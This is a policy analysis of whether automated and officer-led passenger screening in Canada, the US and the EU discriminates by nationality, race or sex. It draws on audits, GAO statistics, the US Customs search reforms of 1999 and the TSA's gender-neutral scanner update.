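The CBSA's *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens* was the only one of the three inquiries to compare how often the agency selected different groups. GBA+, or Gender-Based Analysis Plus, is the Canadian government's method for assessing how a policy affects different groups. The evaluation covered the financial years from 2014–15 to 2020–21. It used citizenship as a rough guide to race and ethnicity, with the caveat that citizenship is a poor guide for countries with diverse populations. The published version omits most of the figures and the names of most countries.

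#### Proportionate targeting on some flights

The most favourable result was for contraband targets on flights from one unnamed country. Scenarios and manual selection both picked passengers of certain nationalities roughly in proportion to their numbers on those flights. The evaluators found no indication that the agency disproportionately targeted citizens who might belong to a racialised group, the Canadian term for groups that society treats as non-white. But scenarios did not select another nationality in proportion, and redactions hide whether they targeted it too often or too rarely.

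This is evidence against the claim that the CBSA picks out foreigners of certain backgrounds on every flight. But it compares passengers who had boarded in the same country, so it cannot detect unfairness in the choice of departure countries. If an agency gives flights from one country ten times as much attention, everyone on those flights is more likely to be searched, even if the agency treats them all alike. Most of them may belong to the same ethnic group.

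#### Unequal results elsewhere

The evaluation found this kind of difference between departure countries. Scenarios produced the most contraband targets on flights from a country that accounted for about 1% of arriving passengers. Only 3% of those targets led to a result, compared with 6% of contraband targets overall. Flights from another country received 5% of the targets, and 52% of those led to a result. If these rates are all calculated the same way, those targets accounted for more than two fifths of all the results.

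The evaluators suggested that the CBSA consider shifting its attention to flights with higher risk. The lower hit rate suggests, but does not prove, that the agency used weaker evidence to select people on flights from the most heavily targeted country. The evaluation did not measure the value or quantity of what officers seized, and an agency may accept a lower hit rate when it is looking for large shipments of drugs. The CBSA says the targeting centre has since deactivated some scenarios that name a particular departure country, but the redactions make it impossible to know whether that is the same country.

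Officers' manual choices raise a similar question about nationality. On flights from one country, they issued disproportionately few contraband targets for American citizens, but those targets often led to results. Officers may have wanted stronger evidence before targeting an American. Alternatively, the Americans on those flights may have included a few people who were obviously suspicious and many who were not.

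The evaluators also grouped travellers by the average income of their country of citizenship, and compared the targeting centre's contraband targets with the people officers picked out in person at the airport. The centre's targets matched the income mix of arriving passengers more closely than the officers' choices did. This suggests officers' discretion at the airport was a larger source of imbalance than selection before the flight, at least between richer and poorer countries. It does not show that software is fairer than people, because the centre's figures combine targets chosen by automated scenarios with targets chosen manually.

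#### What the data could not show

The evaluators could not determine whether the centre targeted men and women equally. Some scenarios, mostly those for national security, specified a sex, but the centre did not record the sex of the people it targeted. Officers also tended to leave sex out when they entered a target in the agency's main enforcement database, because a target with fewer details was more likely to match the right traveller.

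Airlines send the CBSA every passenger's sex, age and nationality, and Canadian law allows the agency to use them, so a ban on sensitive data did not cause this problem. The agency could have compared selection rates by all three if it had kept and linked its records.

Race was harder to study, because airline data do not include it. Officers may record a traveller's apparent race after a search, to help identify the person, but the CBSA did not use this information for analysis. According to the evaluation, if the public accused the CBSA of racial discrimination, the agency could "neither prove nor disprove" the charge with its own data.

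Traveller complaints and a staff survey also gave some reason for concern, but they were inconclusive. Of 633 complaints from air travellers, 71 alleged unfair or disrespectful treatment related to race, ethnicity or national origin. In the staff survey, a quarter of border officers said they had seen a colleague discriminate. Of those officers, 71% thought race was at least part of the reason, and 76% named national or ethnic origin. Neither the complaint figures nor the survey results separate travellers selected by the targeting centre from those whom officers picked out themselves.

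### The agency's replies and follow-up

The CBSA accepted all five of NSIRA's recommendations, but in replies that NSIRA published, it said it was satisfied that its targeting was justified and said the problem was mainly documentation. It promised to record the information that supports each indicator, continue reviewing every scenario annually, and examine its procedures and training. It also said it was developing ways to collect data on different groups. NSIRA had suggested that a separate unit hold this data.

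CBSA managers also agreed with the recommendations of the 2022 evaluation. Their action plan included deciding which group data to collect, making more anti-bias training compulsory, and finding out why officers were reluctant to report discrimination by colleagues.

Targeting officers had received no specific human rights training before NSIRA's review, but in early 2022 the CBSA added compulsory courses, including one on preventing racial profiling. The CBSA later reported that its intelligence and enforcement branch had drawn up a plan to help its programmes report their effects by gender and other characteristics. A pilot project to collect such data began in three programmes in January 2023, but it did not include passenger targeting.

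These are mostly changes to training, records and planning. They could make the next audit much more informative but do not show whether the scenarios that NSIRA criticised have changed or whether selection has become less unequal.

### A compliance score at land crossings

The CBSA has introduced a different kind of system at the land border, the Traveller Compliance Indicator (TCI), which gives officers a real-time assessment of how likely a traveller is to break border rules. The agency used to give air passengers individual risk scores too, but replaced them with scenarios to align its methods with those of the United States.

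The TCI has run as a pilot at six land crossings since 2023, according to CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’* (2025). The CBSA planned to extend it to all land crossings by late 2027. CIC News' *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (2025) reported that airports and seaports would follow, but an agency spokesman gave CP24 no date. The system cost about 15.3 million Canadian dollars to develop. Officers still decide whether to send someone to secondary examination, and the agency expects the score to reduce examinations that find nothing.

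#### What goes into the score

The CBSA has published little about the TCI's inputs. In *Crossing the Line*, the immigration lawyer Bellissimo (2025) says that the TCI uses up to five years of CBSA records, including how often someone travels, their previous entries, the type of identification they carry and details of their vehicle. Moving2Canada, a website for immigrants, also describes a score built on five years of data. These accounts don't make clear whether the TCI uses nationality, age or sex directly. The type of identification could reveal something about nationality, since a permanent resident card, for example, shows that its holder is not a Canadian citizen.

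A traveller's record at the border depends partly on whom officers chose to examine, as seizure records do, even though it concerns the person's own conduct and may look like a fair basis for a score. Suppose two drivers each cross the border 20 times in five years and carry undeclared goods on 2% of trips. Officers examine the first driver on a fifth of trips and the second on a fiftieth, and find the goods whenever they look. The first driver then has a 7.7% chance of having at least one recorded offence, compared with 0.8% for the second. A score that counts recorded offences is therefore more likely to rate the first driver as the greater risk.

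Developers could reduce this distortion by also counting the examinations that found nothing. Whether the CBSA has done so is not public.

#### Checks for bias

The CBSA told CP24 that it had taken steps to limit bias and planned to monitor the tool's performance across "equity groups". Ebrahim Bagheri, who studies responsible AI at the University of Toronto, doubts this will be enough. He argues that developers have usually done what they can to avoid bias by the time they finish a system, so improving it further requires independent scrutiny. He also expects officers to defer to the score, even though they formally make the decision.

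The CBSA has published an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for another of its automated systems, a tool that checks exports. Canadian federal bodies complete this questionnaire to estimate the risks of an automated system. No such assessment, or any other test for bias, appears to be public for the TCI.

There also seems to have been no public report in 2026 on the expansion's progress, so late 2027 remains the latest known completion date. Meanwhile, the CBSA plans to collect more information from travellers before they reach the land border. *Canada plans major overhaul of passport checks at US border* (Percival, 2026) describes a voluntary system, due to start in early 2028, for submitting a photograph, customs declaration and licence plate number. It is unclear whether the TCI would use these data.

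The TCI may be harder to audit than the scenarios. NSIRA could read a scenario and see that it named a nationality or relied on an opinion piece. If the TCI is a learned score with many small weights, auditors will learn much less from reading it and will have to compare its results for different groups. The CBSA's evaluation found in 2022 that the agency was not making such comparisons for any of its work with travellers.

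## What do reviews of European and American pre-flight screening show?

European and American officials have reviewed pre-flight screening several times since 1997. They usually tried to find out whether the software received sensitive data. They judged whether it selected some groups more often than others mostly from the wording of the rules, and seldom from counts of the passengers selected.

### The first American system

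In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was preparing to introduce Computer Assisted Passenger Screening (CAPS), a system for selecting which checked luggage needed extra security. A White House commission set up after the crash of TWA Flight 800 wanted a civil rights review first, and the Department of Justice (1997) carried it out.

CAPS used only what passengers told airlines about their current trip. The FAA gave each factor a positive or negative score, and the airline's computer added up the scores and selected everyone below a cut-off. It also selected some passengers at random, but didn't show check-in staff which selections were random. For most selected passengers, the airline either made sure they had boarded before it loaded their bags or put the bags through an explosives detector.

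The Department's reviewers received detailed briefings on the secret factors, watched a demonstration by Northwest Airlines and obtained data from the airline's field test. They found that CAPS did not consider race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion or gender. It also excluded passengers' names and style of dress, because these could be directly associated with the banned characteristics. In this respect the American ban went further than the later European one, which allows names to be used. CAPS distinguished to a limited degree between American citizens and people travelling on foreign passports, and the reviewers considered this distinction justified.

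The reviewers also considered whether CAPS might affect groups unequally, although they believed that neither the Constitution nor any federal statute prohibited unintended effects of this kind. They concluded that it would have no "unjustified disparate impact" on any group. This could mean that they found equal selection rates, or that they found a difference they thought security justified. Their report gives no selection rates by group and does not explain whether they sorted Northwest's passengers into groups or how they could have done so.

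The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Review of FAA Passenger Screening Proposal Concludes It Won't Discriminate* (1997), a press release, lists five recommendations, including a second review once CAPS was in use. The full report recommended holding this review about a year after the launch, using complaints and statistics on the people selected. But the system's privacy rules would have made such a review difficult. Airlines were not to keep individual scores or the information used to calculate them, so reviewers could have compared groups only if someone had compiled the statistics at the time of screening.

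The second review had not been scheduled by September 1999, almost two years after the target date for the launch, according to Dennis Reading, the FAA's security manager at Detroit's main airport. He was speaking at a public forum recorded in the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Civil Rights Issues Facing Arab Americans in Michigan*. He added that the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Transportation had carried out a separate periodic review to make sure CAPS did not target any group.

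Arab Americans at the forum doubted this. Radwan Khoury, who ran a community organisation, had twice been selected at a Washington airport, and asked why he met the profile on those trips but not on his many others. Maya Berry of the Arab American Institute pointed out that if the secret criteria included destinations such as Lebanon or Syria, they would affect Arab Americans disproportionately. Mohammad Elahi, of a local Islamic centre, said he had been stopped on some trips but not on many others, and could not be sure why.

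These accounts are weak evidence about CAPS. A system that scores each trip separately and adds random selections will pick the same person on some trips and not on others, whether or not it is biased. Some witnesses also described border officers or foreign airports, where CAPS did not operate. But Berry's argument about destinations did not depend on anyone's experience, and excluding names and dress did not address it.

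The published description of the factors somewhat supports her concern. Katie Corrigan, legislative counsel for the American Civil Liberties Union, told a House committee that CAPS evaluated about 40 pieces of data, most of them secret. The known ones included the passenger's address, travelling companions and method of payment. An address can be a fairly strong clue to ethnicity in a segregated city. The Justice Department had ruled out characteristics "directly associated" with ethnicity, but it did not explain how strong an association had to be to count as direct.

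### Joint reviews of masked data

The EU's 2012 agreement with the United States provides for regular joint reviews of how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handles European booking data. DHS keeps these data in its Automated Targeting System, which checks travellers against law enforcement databases and "targeting rules", the American name for screening rules. The system must mask sensitive codes and terms, so European reviewers have checked whether it does.

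The reviewers had considerable access. For one review, the European Commission sent five officials and two outside experts to the American targeting centre, where a senior analyst ran the databases in front of them and explained the results. DHS had also answered a written questionnaire. The European Commission (2013) let DHS comment on inaccuracies in that year's report and on information unsuitable for publication, but the conclusions were the EU team's own.

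The next review took place in 2015. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission considered that DHS had complied with all the 2013 recommendations or improved on them. The European Commission's *Security Union* (2017) reported that DHS was masking and deleting sensitive data as required. It also recommended that the American authorities regularly check their list of sensitive codes, so that the system would block all such data automatically.

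The reviewers' favourable finding therefore applied to the list as it was at the time, and would remain true only if someone kept adding new codes.

A broader evaluation followed in 2019. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021), it aimed to assess the agreement's results, effectiveness, necessity and proportionality. The EU team visited DHS again and spoke to analysts who worked with the data. DHS provided some information on condition that the team treat it as classified. The team also assessed how DHS approves its targeting rules and processes sensitive data. But the document's list of evidence, which covers the questionnaire, site visits, internal documents, earlier reviews and case law, includes no comparison of selection rates between groups.

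Much of the published evidence consists of individual successes. In January 2015, for example, officers questioned a man because his booking resembled those of known terrorists, and found images related to terrorism on his device. Such cases show that booking data can lead to people the authorities would otherwise have missed, but not how many innocent passengers the same rule selected or who they were. More than 135 million travellers reached the United States by air in the 2019 financial year, so even a rule that matched one in 100,000 of them would have selected over 1,300 people.

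One of the cases also shows how officers can learn a traveller's religion without seeing it in the booking. In 2019 DHS selected an American citizen returning from Europe because his past bookings matched a pattern used by suspected terrorists. When officers asked whether he knew anyone involved in the Syrian conflict, he told them that he had attended a mosque that was raising money for it. They then found pictures of weapons and a video of militants on his device, and referred him for investigation. Masking a meal code would not have kept his religion from the officers who referred him, though his answer may well have been relevant to their inquiry.

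### The Commission's review of the EU system

The EU's PNR Directive required the European Commission to review how member states were applying it. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) sets out the evidence. Consultants assessed the national laws of 23 states and sent questionnaires to their authorities. Commission officials visited six countries, collected statistics and case studies, and held workshops with the people who run the systems.

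#### Filters and breaches

National authorities told the Commission that their software made it "technically impossible" to collect or process sensitive data, and that it would block or delete any such data an airline sent. European reviewers had watched the American system in operation. But in its passage on filtering in Europe, the Commission relied on the authorities' assurances and described no tests in which someone submitted bookings with sensitive codes or searched stored records for them.

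The Commission had better evidence about the national laws, because the consultants could read them. It found these gaps, without naming the countries concerned:

| Requirement of the directive | States with a gap in their law |
|---|---|
| Prohibit processing of sensitive data | 2 |
| Delete sensitive data immediately | 1 |
| Prohibit discriminatory screening rules and rules based on sensitive data | 4 |
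| Require authorities that act on matches not to discriminate | 5 |

Most states had therefore adopted the bans correctly, but more states had gaps in their provisions on discriminatory use than in their provisions on holding the data. A gap makes it harder for a passenger to rely on the missing rule in court. It does not prove that a unit acted unlawfully, since the unit's internal instructions may have contained the rule.

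Some states had also weakened the means of checking compliance. Three did not correctly require units to log all the information that the directive specifies, and another three gave national supervisors inadequate access to the logs or none. Four did not explicitly allow the unit's data protection officer to report unlawful processing to the supervisor. In many units, that officer helps write and review the screening rules to make sure they are proportionate and non-discriminatory. This may catch a badly designed rule before anyone uses it, but the officer may later have to assess a rule that he or she helped approve.

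#### How many passengers the systems matched

The Commission published two rates for each year. The first is the share of passengers whom the software matched with a database or a screening rule. The second is the share who remained after an officer reviewed the matches, and whose details the unit then passed to the police or another authority. The table converts both rates into numbers per million passengers.

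| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by software | 2,500 (0.25%) | 5,900 (0.59%) |
| Confirmed or passed on after review | 400 (0.04%) | 1,100 (0.11%) |
| Cleared by an officer | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of matches cleared | 84% | 81% |

The Court of Justice based its 2022 remark that at least five in six matches were false on these figures. That is about right for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019, when the share was closer to four in five. The Commission warned that the national statistics were not fully standardised and could not support hard quantitative analysis. Some countries were still connecting airlines to their systems, which may partly explain why the match rate more than doubled in a year.

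The rates combine matches against databases with matches against screening rules, and the two can discriminate in different ways. Korff argued in his 2015 report that passport data are enough to find people the authorities already know, so the only reason to demand everyone's booking records is to profile them. The Commission gives another reason, which is that booking data arrive one or two days before departure and leave more time to prepare an arrest. In 2020 some states had only begun to use screening rules, so a large part of the matches may have come from databases, but the published totals do not show what share did.

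The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who has the same name as someone on a watchlist. Such errors may affect some groups more than others. Suppose one in 200 passengers from one community shares any given listed name from that community, while in another community only one in 5,000 does. If the software compares only names, each listed name will produce false matches at 25 times the rate in the first community. Comparing dates of birth as well would remove most of these matches in both communities, but the rate could still be 25 times as high in the first.

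The Commission concluded from the low rates that the systems affect few honest travellers. That is fair for passengers as a whole, but an overall rate does not show how the burden is shared among groups. A rate of 0.59% could mean that the software matches all groups at the same rate, or that it matches 4.1% of a minority that makes up 5% of passengers and 0.41% of everyone else.

Statistics on outcomes are also limited. Units in some countries complained that the police seldom told them what happened to the passengers they referred. The police cited confidentiality and unfinished investigations, and in one country they believed they had no legal basis for giving feedback on individual cases. Without this feedback, a unit cannot calculate its overall hit rate, let alone compare hit rates between nationalities.

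As in the American evaluation, case studies filled part of the gap. In one, a unit wrote a screening rule after the arrest of several drug smugglers, and the rule led officers to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin. But the case study does not report how many other passengers the rule matched, or how often officers had searched people from that airport before the first arrests.

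### After the Court's judgment

The Court of Justice's 2022 judgment required units to avoid indirect as well as direct discrimination, but officials have so far concentrated on whether national laws reflect the judgment rather than on screening results. Almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) found a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" among member states. The Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, relied on what it knew of national progress and did not inspect any screening rules or count any passengers for the statement.

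The Board's guidance could nevertheless affect which rules units keep. The Board considers that before a unit screens anyone with a rule, the facts behind it must be able to support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and that a police officer's subjective expectation is not enough. If units applied this test strictly, they would have to drop rules based on little more than an analyst's impression of a route or nationality. The Board also wants states to explain how they will balance passengers' right to challenge discriminatory criteria against secrecy.

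The judgment also makes later measurement harder. Units may no longer keep every passenger's data for five years. After six months, they may keep only the records of people with an objective connection to terrorism or serious crime, though they can keep logs of what they did for five years. An auditor checking a flight a year later may therefore be able to see that the unit deleted a sensitive field, but may not have the records of unselected passengers needed for comparison with those it selected. National officials would need to calculate selection rates within the first six months, or keep totals that let them do so later.

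The Commission is also evaluating the directive again, according to the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)*, its web page on the subject.

### Is PNR analysis discriminatory in itself?

Defenders of PNR analysis deny that it risks discrimination merely because it is automated profiling, and the Commission's 2020 review gives several arguments for their position. It describes screening rules as "abstract profiles" of criminals' travel habits, such as paying in cash, booking at the last minute or carrying luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. According to the Commission, the software compares passengers with these patterns but does not profile each person's character or background. The Commission also argues that units cannot base criteria on sensitive data because they do not collect it, and that an officer checks every match.

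The argument about conduct is convincing for some rules. If a suspected trafficker's credit card pays for a stranger's ticket, a unit has a specific reason to look at the booking, whatever the passenger's origin. Other indicators are less neutral. National authorities told the Commission that they look for routes that are longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose. A smuggler may take such a route to avoid controls, but an honest passenger may take it because their nationality requires a visa to change planes at the more convenient airport. Although the rule describes conduct, visa law makes that conduct more common among some nationalities.

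The Commission's account of the filters supports the claim that units obey the ban on holding sensitive data, but not its conclusion that rules based on ethnicity or religion have become impossible. Names and routes remain in the record, and an analyst can still use them in place of the missing data.

Officer review reduces the number of people affected, since it removed about four fifths of the matches. But the European figures, like the Canadian ones, are not broken down by group, so they cannot show whether review also made the burden more equal.

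A more practical defence is that the alternatives may be worse. DHS told the European team that without booking data its officers would have to question every traveller more intrusively. In Detroit, Reading said that staff using the manual system before CAPS could have selected people for their dress, ethnicity or mannerisms. A computer that has no data on any of these might well be an improvement. The Justice Department could have tested this in 1997, when the FAA was about to replace the manual system with CAPS. It reported that both systems were non-discriminatory but did not compare the groups that each selected, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

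Kuşkonmaz's critique, *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* (2026), describes screening before arrival as sorting people into risk categories unknown to them, based on how they travel. On this view, a unit that chooses the categories decides which travellers will count as risky, rather than only finding people who were already suspects. If the chosen travel patterns are common in one diaspora, its members will become suspects more often even though no rule mentions them.

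The reviews neither confirm nor refute this. Canada's auditors found rules that depended heavily on nationality and data related to it, so the concern is realistic. But that finding does not automatically apply to European units, whose rules are different and often classified. A PNR rule can also affect all groups about equally, so PNR analysis is not discriminatory by definition. The risk depends on the particular rules, the watchlists and how officers handle the matches.

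Critics also say that secrecy prevents anyone from testing the system. This is largely true for passengers and independent researchers, and the agencies have a plausible reason for it, since a smuggler who knew the criteria could book differently. But secrecy doesn't fully explain why official reviewers published so little about groups. The Justice Department knew the CAPS factors, and the European team accepted classified information from DHS. Publishing a selection rate for each nationality, at least for large groups, would not have to reveal the rule that produced it.

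### When a deletion has no effect

Checking whether sensitive data has been deleted is comparatively simple. An auditor can send the system test bookings that contain a Muslim meal code, a wheelchair request and a remark about dialysis, then search the database for those details. If none remain in any field, the filter worked for those bookings. The European reviewers came closest to such a test in the United States, where they could watch the databases in use.

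Even a successful test of the filter would not show that it changes whom the system selects. American officials told GAO that their targeting rules never use religion. If so, masking Muslim meal codes does not change whom the rules match, and any inequality caused by routes or watchlists remains. Masking can make a difference only afterwards, when an officer reviews the match without seeing a meal request that might have influenced the decision. Reviewers could measure that difference by giving two groups of officers the same files, masking the meal code for only one group, and comparing how many passengers each group cleared.

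## What changed when airport searches and scanners stopped using race or sex?

Two American agencies changed how they chose air passengers for body searches and published figures from before and after. The US Customs Service, which looked for smuggled goods, rewrote its search rules in 1999. It then searched far fewer people and found contraband on a larger share of them. In 2023 the TSA finished installing scanner software that no longer requires a passenger's sex as an input, and its officers then patted down about half as many passengers. Neither case isolates the effect of removing an attribute, because Customs' written rules had already barred the use of race and the agency made many other changes that year, while the TSA replaced the whole algorithm.

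### Customs searches before the reforms

Databases and intelligence units suggested flights and passengers to search, but customs officers made the decision. An officer who suspected someone of hiding drugs could frisk them, and could then strip-search them or send them for a medical X-ray. In the 1998 financial year, officers searched 50,892 of the 71.5 million passengers who arrived by air, according to the announcement of a 1999 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives. By then the agency faced several lawsuits, including one by nearly 100 African American women.

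The announcement said 43.3% of those searched were Black or Hispanic, while Government Executive's *Customs Service to study discrimination complaints* (1999) reported 60% for body searches and X-rays. Missing records may explain part of the difference. In the agency's data for 1997 and 1998, Black and Hispanic passengers made up 43% of everyone searched, but 56% of those whose race officers had recorded. None of these percentages shows whether officers picked Black and Hispanic passengers too often, because nobody knew what share of all arriving passengers was Black or Hispanic.

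GAO's *U.S. Customs Service* (2000) analysed about 102,000 searches from those two years. It had no data on the other 140 million or so arrivals, so the auditors could not study whom officers chose to search, only how far officers went after the first frisk and what they found. The table gives GAO's estimates for American citizens in 1998, with hit rates converted here from odds to percentages.

| | Strip-searches per 1,000 people only frisked | X-rays per 1,000 people only frisked | Hit rate, strip-searches | Hit rate, X-rays |
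|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 82 | 5 | 20% | 37% |
| White women | 82 | 7 | 16% | 37% |
| Black men | 51 | 46 | 38% | 37% |
| Black women | 142 | 64 | 22% | 22% |
| Hispanic men | 22 | 20 | 37% | 25% |
| Hispanic women | 61 | 27 | 31% | 25% |
| Asian men | 9 | 1 | 20% | Too few |
| Asian women | 26 | 1 | 16% | Too few |

Some groups have identical figures because GAO used a statistical model that evens out differences small enough to be chance.

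Officers strip-searched and X-rayed Black women more often than any other group, yet X-rays of Black women found contraband least often. This suggests that officers sent them for X-rays on weaker evidence. The other results do not show a simple pattern of bias against minorities. Officers strip-searched white men more often than Black men, but found contraband on white men about half as often. They X-rayed Black men nearly nine times as often as white men, but the X-rays found contraband at the same rate in both groups.

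The study became known for its finding that Black women were nine times as likely as white women to have an X-ray after a frisk. That number depends on a model that applied the same racial ratio to men and women. Among women whom officers only frisked, the raw counts for 1998 are 33 X-rays for 719 Black women and 15 for 1,352 white women, so the rate for Black women was about four times as high. In 1997 it was about eight times as high. The disparity was large in both years, but its exact size is less certain than the headlines implied.

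Customs did not dispute the statistics but said that other factors, such as the country of departure, could influence an officer's decision. GAO could not test this because the database did not record where flights came from. If officers were X-raying Black women because of the routes they flew, the disparity would remain, and the low hit rate would still need explaining.

Customs also said it was pleased that GAO had found no pattern of discriminatory selection. GAO replied that it had not examined the causes of the patterns, and so had not assessed discrimination. *Trade and Passenger Processing* (2002), an evaluation by the Office of Inspector General at the Treasury Department, which oversaw Customs, nevertheless reported that GAO "did not find" that officers had selected people in a discriminatory way.

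### Which reform made the difference?

According to Ramirez, Hoopes and Quinlan (2003), in *Defining Racial Profiling in a Post September 11 World*, the later improvement came from a single change in 1999, when Customs removed race from the factors officers considered and told them to rely on behaviour and intelligence instead. Customs then conducted 70% fewer searches, and the hit rate rose from about 5% to over 15%.

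The first part of this account is doubtful, because race was not officially a factor before 1999, though it may have influenced officers in practice. In April 1999, Raymond Kelly, who ran the agency, said that singling people out by race was not its policy, but that he wanted to know whether it had "developed into a practice". His remarks appear in *Customs Service Will Review Drug-Search Process for Bias*, a news report copied in the Media Awareness Project's archive of drug-policy coverage.

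Customs did remove a list of 43 factors that could justify a search. Officials had compiled it from experience and past seizures, so it could carry forward any bias in earlier searches. The old guidelines let officers search people who seemed nervous or too calm, or who wore sunglasses or loose clothing, according to Media Awareness Project's *Customs To Change Rules On Body Searches*. None of these is a strong proxy for race, but a list this broad lets an officer find a permitted reason to search almost anyone, including someone chosen because of their race.

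The revised handbook replaced the list with six categories: behaviour, physical signs such as a bulge in the clothing, inconsistent answers, intelligence, a dog alert, and contraband already found on the passenger. Officers could still use a stronger proxy, which was whether the passenger had come from a country known as a source of drugs. In the 70 pre-reform search reports that GAO read, this accounted for 15% of the reasons officers gave, and appearance accounted for another 12%. In 2002 the Treasury Office of Inspector General noted that intelligence analysis might still focus on source countries.

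Customs changed much else at about the same time:

- From May 1999 a supervisor had to approve every pat-down for contraband, though not an immediate frisk for weapons.
- A port director had to approve any search that meant taking a passenger to a medical facility.
- Officers had to record the race, sex and citizenship of everyone they searched, and a new team reported the results by race and sex every week.
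- Officers took new training courses, and some airports offered passengers a body scan instead of a pat-down.

Two thirds of the decline in searches happened before the list in the new handbook could have had much effect. Customs revised the handbook in September 1999, the last month of the financial year, and the annual number of searches had already fallen from 50,892 to 23,108 by then. It fell to about 9,000 in 2000. Supervisor approval began only in the last five months of the 1999 financial year, and two of the four airports GAO visited already required it. Lawsuits, press coverage and Kelly's inquiry may have made officers more cautious before any rule changed.

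The hit rate rose from 3.5% in 1998 to 5.7% in 1999, 14.0% in 2000 and 17.3% in the first half of 2001. The largest increase came in 2000, which was the first full year without the list but also the first full year of supervisor approval and weekly monitoring.

GAO attributes the decline in searches to supervision. It had recommended that Customs compare the characteristics of the people it searched with the results, and use the comparison to decide whom to search. GAO's web page lists this recommendation as closed and not implemented because Customs instead increased supervisory review, which "resulted in fewer searches". This claim is also untested. In GAO's survey, officers said that supervisors approved 93% of the strip-searches they requested and 75% of the X-rays. Refusals alone could not explain so large a decline, so if supervision was the cause, it probably worked mainly by discouraging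 officers from making weak requests.

Customs introduced supervisor approval and the new handbook nationally within a few months. To separate these explanations, it could have introduced supervisor approval at some airports and the handbook at others, then compared the results after a year.

#### Did officers get better at choosing?

Total drug seizures rose only slightly, from 1,164 in 1999 to 1,174 in 2000, according to Media Awareness Project's *Fewer People Searched By Customs In Past Year*. Seizures of heroin, cocaine and ecstasy rose by a quarter. Most of the searches that officers stopped doing seem to be ones that would have found nothing, which is a considerable benefit to innocent travellers, whatever caused the drop in searches.

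The national hit rate is a rougher guide to officers' skill because hit rates varied widely between airports. In 2000, more than half of searches in Miami and Atlanta found a violation, compared with fewer than 4% in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Honolulu. Suppose two airports each search 1,000 people, with hit rates of 50% and 4%. Their combined hit rate is 27%. If the second airport cuts its searches to 200 and its hit rate stays at 4%, the combined rate rises to 42%, even though neither airport has become better at choosing whom to search. The Inspector General did not verify the agency's data or investigate why the airports differed.

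Unlike Canada's border agency, Customs had a baseline. Under a programme called COMPEX, some airports examined a random sample of the passengers whom officers had not picked. At New York's JFK airport in 1997, the passengers officers chose were only about one and a half times as likely to have broken the law as those chosen at random, compared with almost 15 times as likely in Los Angeles the next year. A similar comparison after the reforms, broken down by race, would have been much better evidence than the hit rate alone. However, COMPEX covered all types of examination, and only a small share were personal searches.

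### Did the burden on different groups become more equal?

Searches of Black passengers fell by 60% and searches of Hispanic passengers by 82% between 1998 and 2000, according to the Washington Times' *Customs Says New Procedures Reduce Bias* (2000). The table combines Ramirez and colleagues' published counts with the change in the number of people officers searched without finding anything.

| | Searches, 1998 | Hit rate, 1998 | Searches, 2000 | Hit rate, 2000 | Change in searches that found nothing |
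|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11,765 | 5.8% | 2,931 | 15.8% | −78% |
| Black | 6,141 | 5.9% | 2,437 | 15.8% | −64% |
| Latino | 14,951 | 1.4% | 2,731 | 13.1% | −84% |

Latino passengers benefited most. In 1998 officers searched more of them than of any other group and found contraband on only one in 70 of those searched. By 2000 searches of Latino passengers found contraband about as often as searches of everyone else, so officers had apparently stopped searching them on much weaker evidence than they required for others. Officers also caught more Latino smugglers than before, 358, up from 209.

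Black passengers gained less than the other two groups. Their share of the three groups' searches that found nothing rose from 18% to 30%. The Inspector General's figures, which cover a longer period and include Asian passengers, show the same trend. Black passengers made up 21% of searches with a recorded race in 1999, 27% in 2000 and 32% in the first eight months of 2001, while the white share fell from 35% to 27%.

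The total number of searches had also stopped falling by then. If the rest of 2001 was like its first eight months, officers searched about 9,150 people that year, slightly more than in 2000, and searches of Black passengers rose by almost a fifth. A Black traveller was still much less likely to be searched than in 1998, but Black travellers made up a larger share of the people searched.

The shift does not prove that bias increased. Searches of Black and white passengers had equal hit rates in each year, which gives no sign that officers needed less evidence to search a Black passenger, although equal hit rates can occur even when treatment is unequal. More Black passengers may also have arrived, and the 1998 figures omit many people whose race officers did not record.

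The early results looked better for Black women, the group with the strongest complaint. According to a news report reposted by Rave Radio, Customs data for the first half of the 2000 financial year put them among the passengers least likely to be searched, at half the rate of white men and about the same rate as white women. The report also says officers found drugs on more than half of the people searched. The overall hit rate that year was only 14%, so the comparison probably covers only the more intrusive searches. It is also unclear how Customs calculated Black women's search rate without knowing how many had arrived.

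The Inspector General identified this as the main gap. After reading the new policies and training and watching officers at three airports, the Inspector General judged both reasonable, but concluded that Customs could not verify statistically that officers ignored race until the agency knew the race of all arriving travellers. Customs was planning to test a voluntary survey with the immigration service. In the meantime, there was stronger evidence that officers followed the rules than that the rules had made searches more equal.

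### Scanners and the male or female button

The body scanner software used to receive a protected attribute, sex, and then stopped receiving it. According to TSA's web page for travellers, *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, the older scanners relied on an officer pressing a male or female button.

The software compared each scan with the male or female pattern the officer had chosen and marked anything that did not fit as a possible object under the clothing. If the officer chose the wrong sex, a woman might trigger an alarm at the chest and a man might trigger one at the groin. For some transgender passengers, neither button was right. A transgender woman with breasts who had not had genital surgery could set off the groin alarm if the officer chose female and the chest alarm if the officer chose male. Prostheses could also cause alarms. After an alarm, an officer had to pat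 down the area, which advocacy groups told GAO was invasive and traumatic.

The software used sex to interpret the scan, not to decide that men or women were more suspicious. The lending model similarly used gender to correct misleading data. If the TSA had only removed the buttons and compared everyone with the male pattern, the scanners would probably have raised alarms on far more women. The TSA needed new software that could recognise the normal variety of bodies without anyone entering the passenger's sex. The scan still shows the shape of the body, so the new software may still respond to physical sex characteristics.

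#### Did the update halve false alarms?

The TSA's figure of 50% began as a forecast. The agency's web page describes "an opportunity" to improve detection, halve the false alarm rate and introduce gender-neutral screening with an algorithm that the TSA planned to install by the end of June 2023. In January 2025, a year and a half after that deadline, the page still gave the forecast instead of a measured result.

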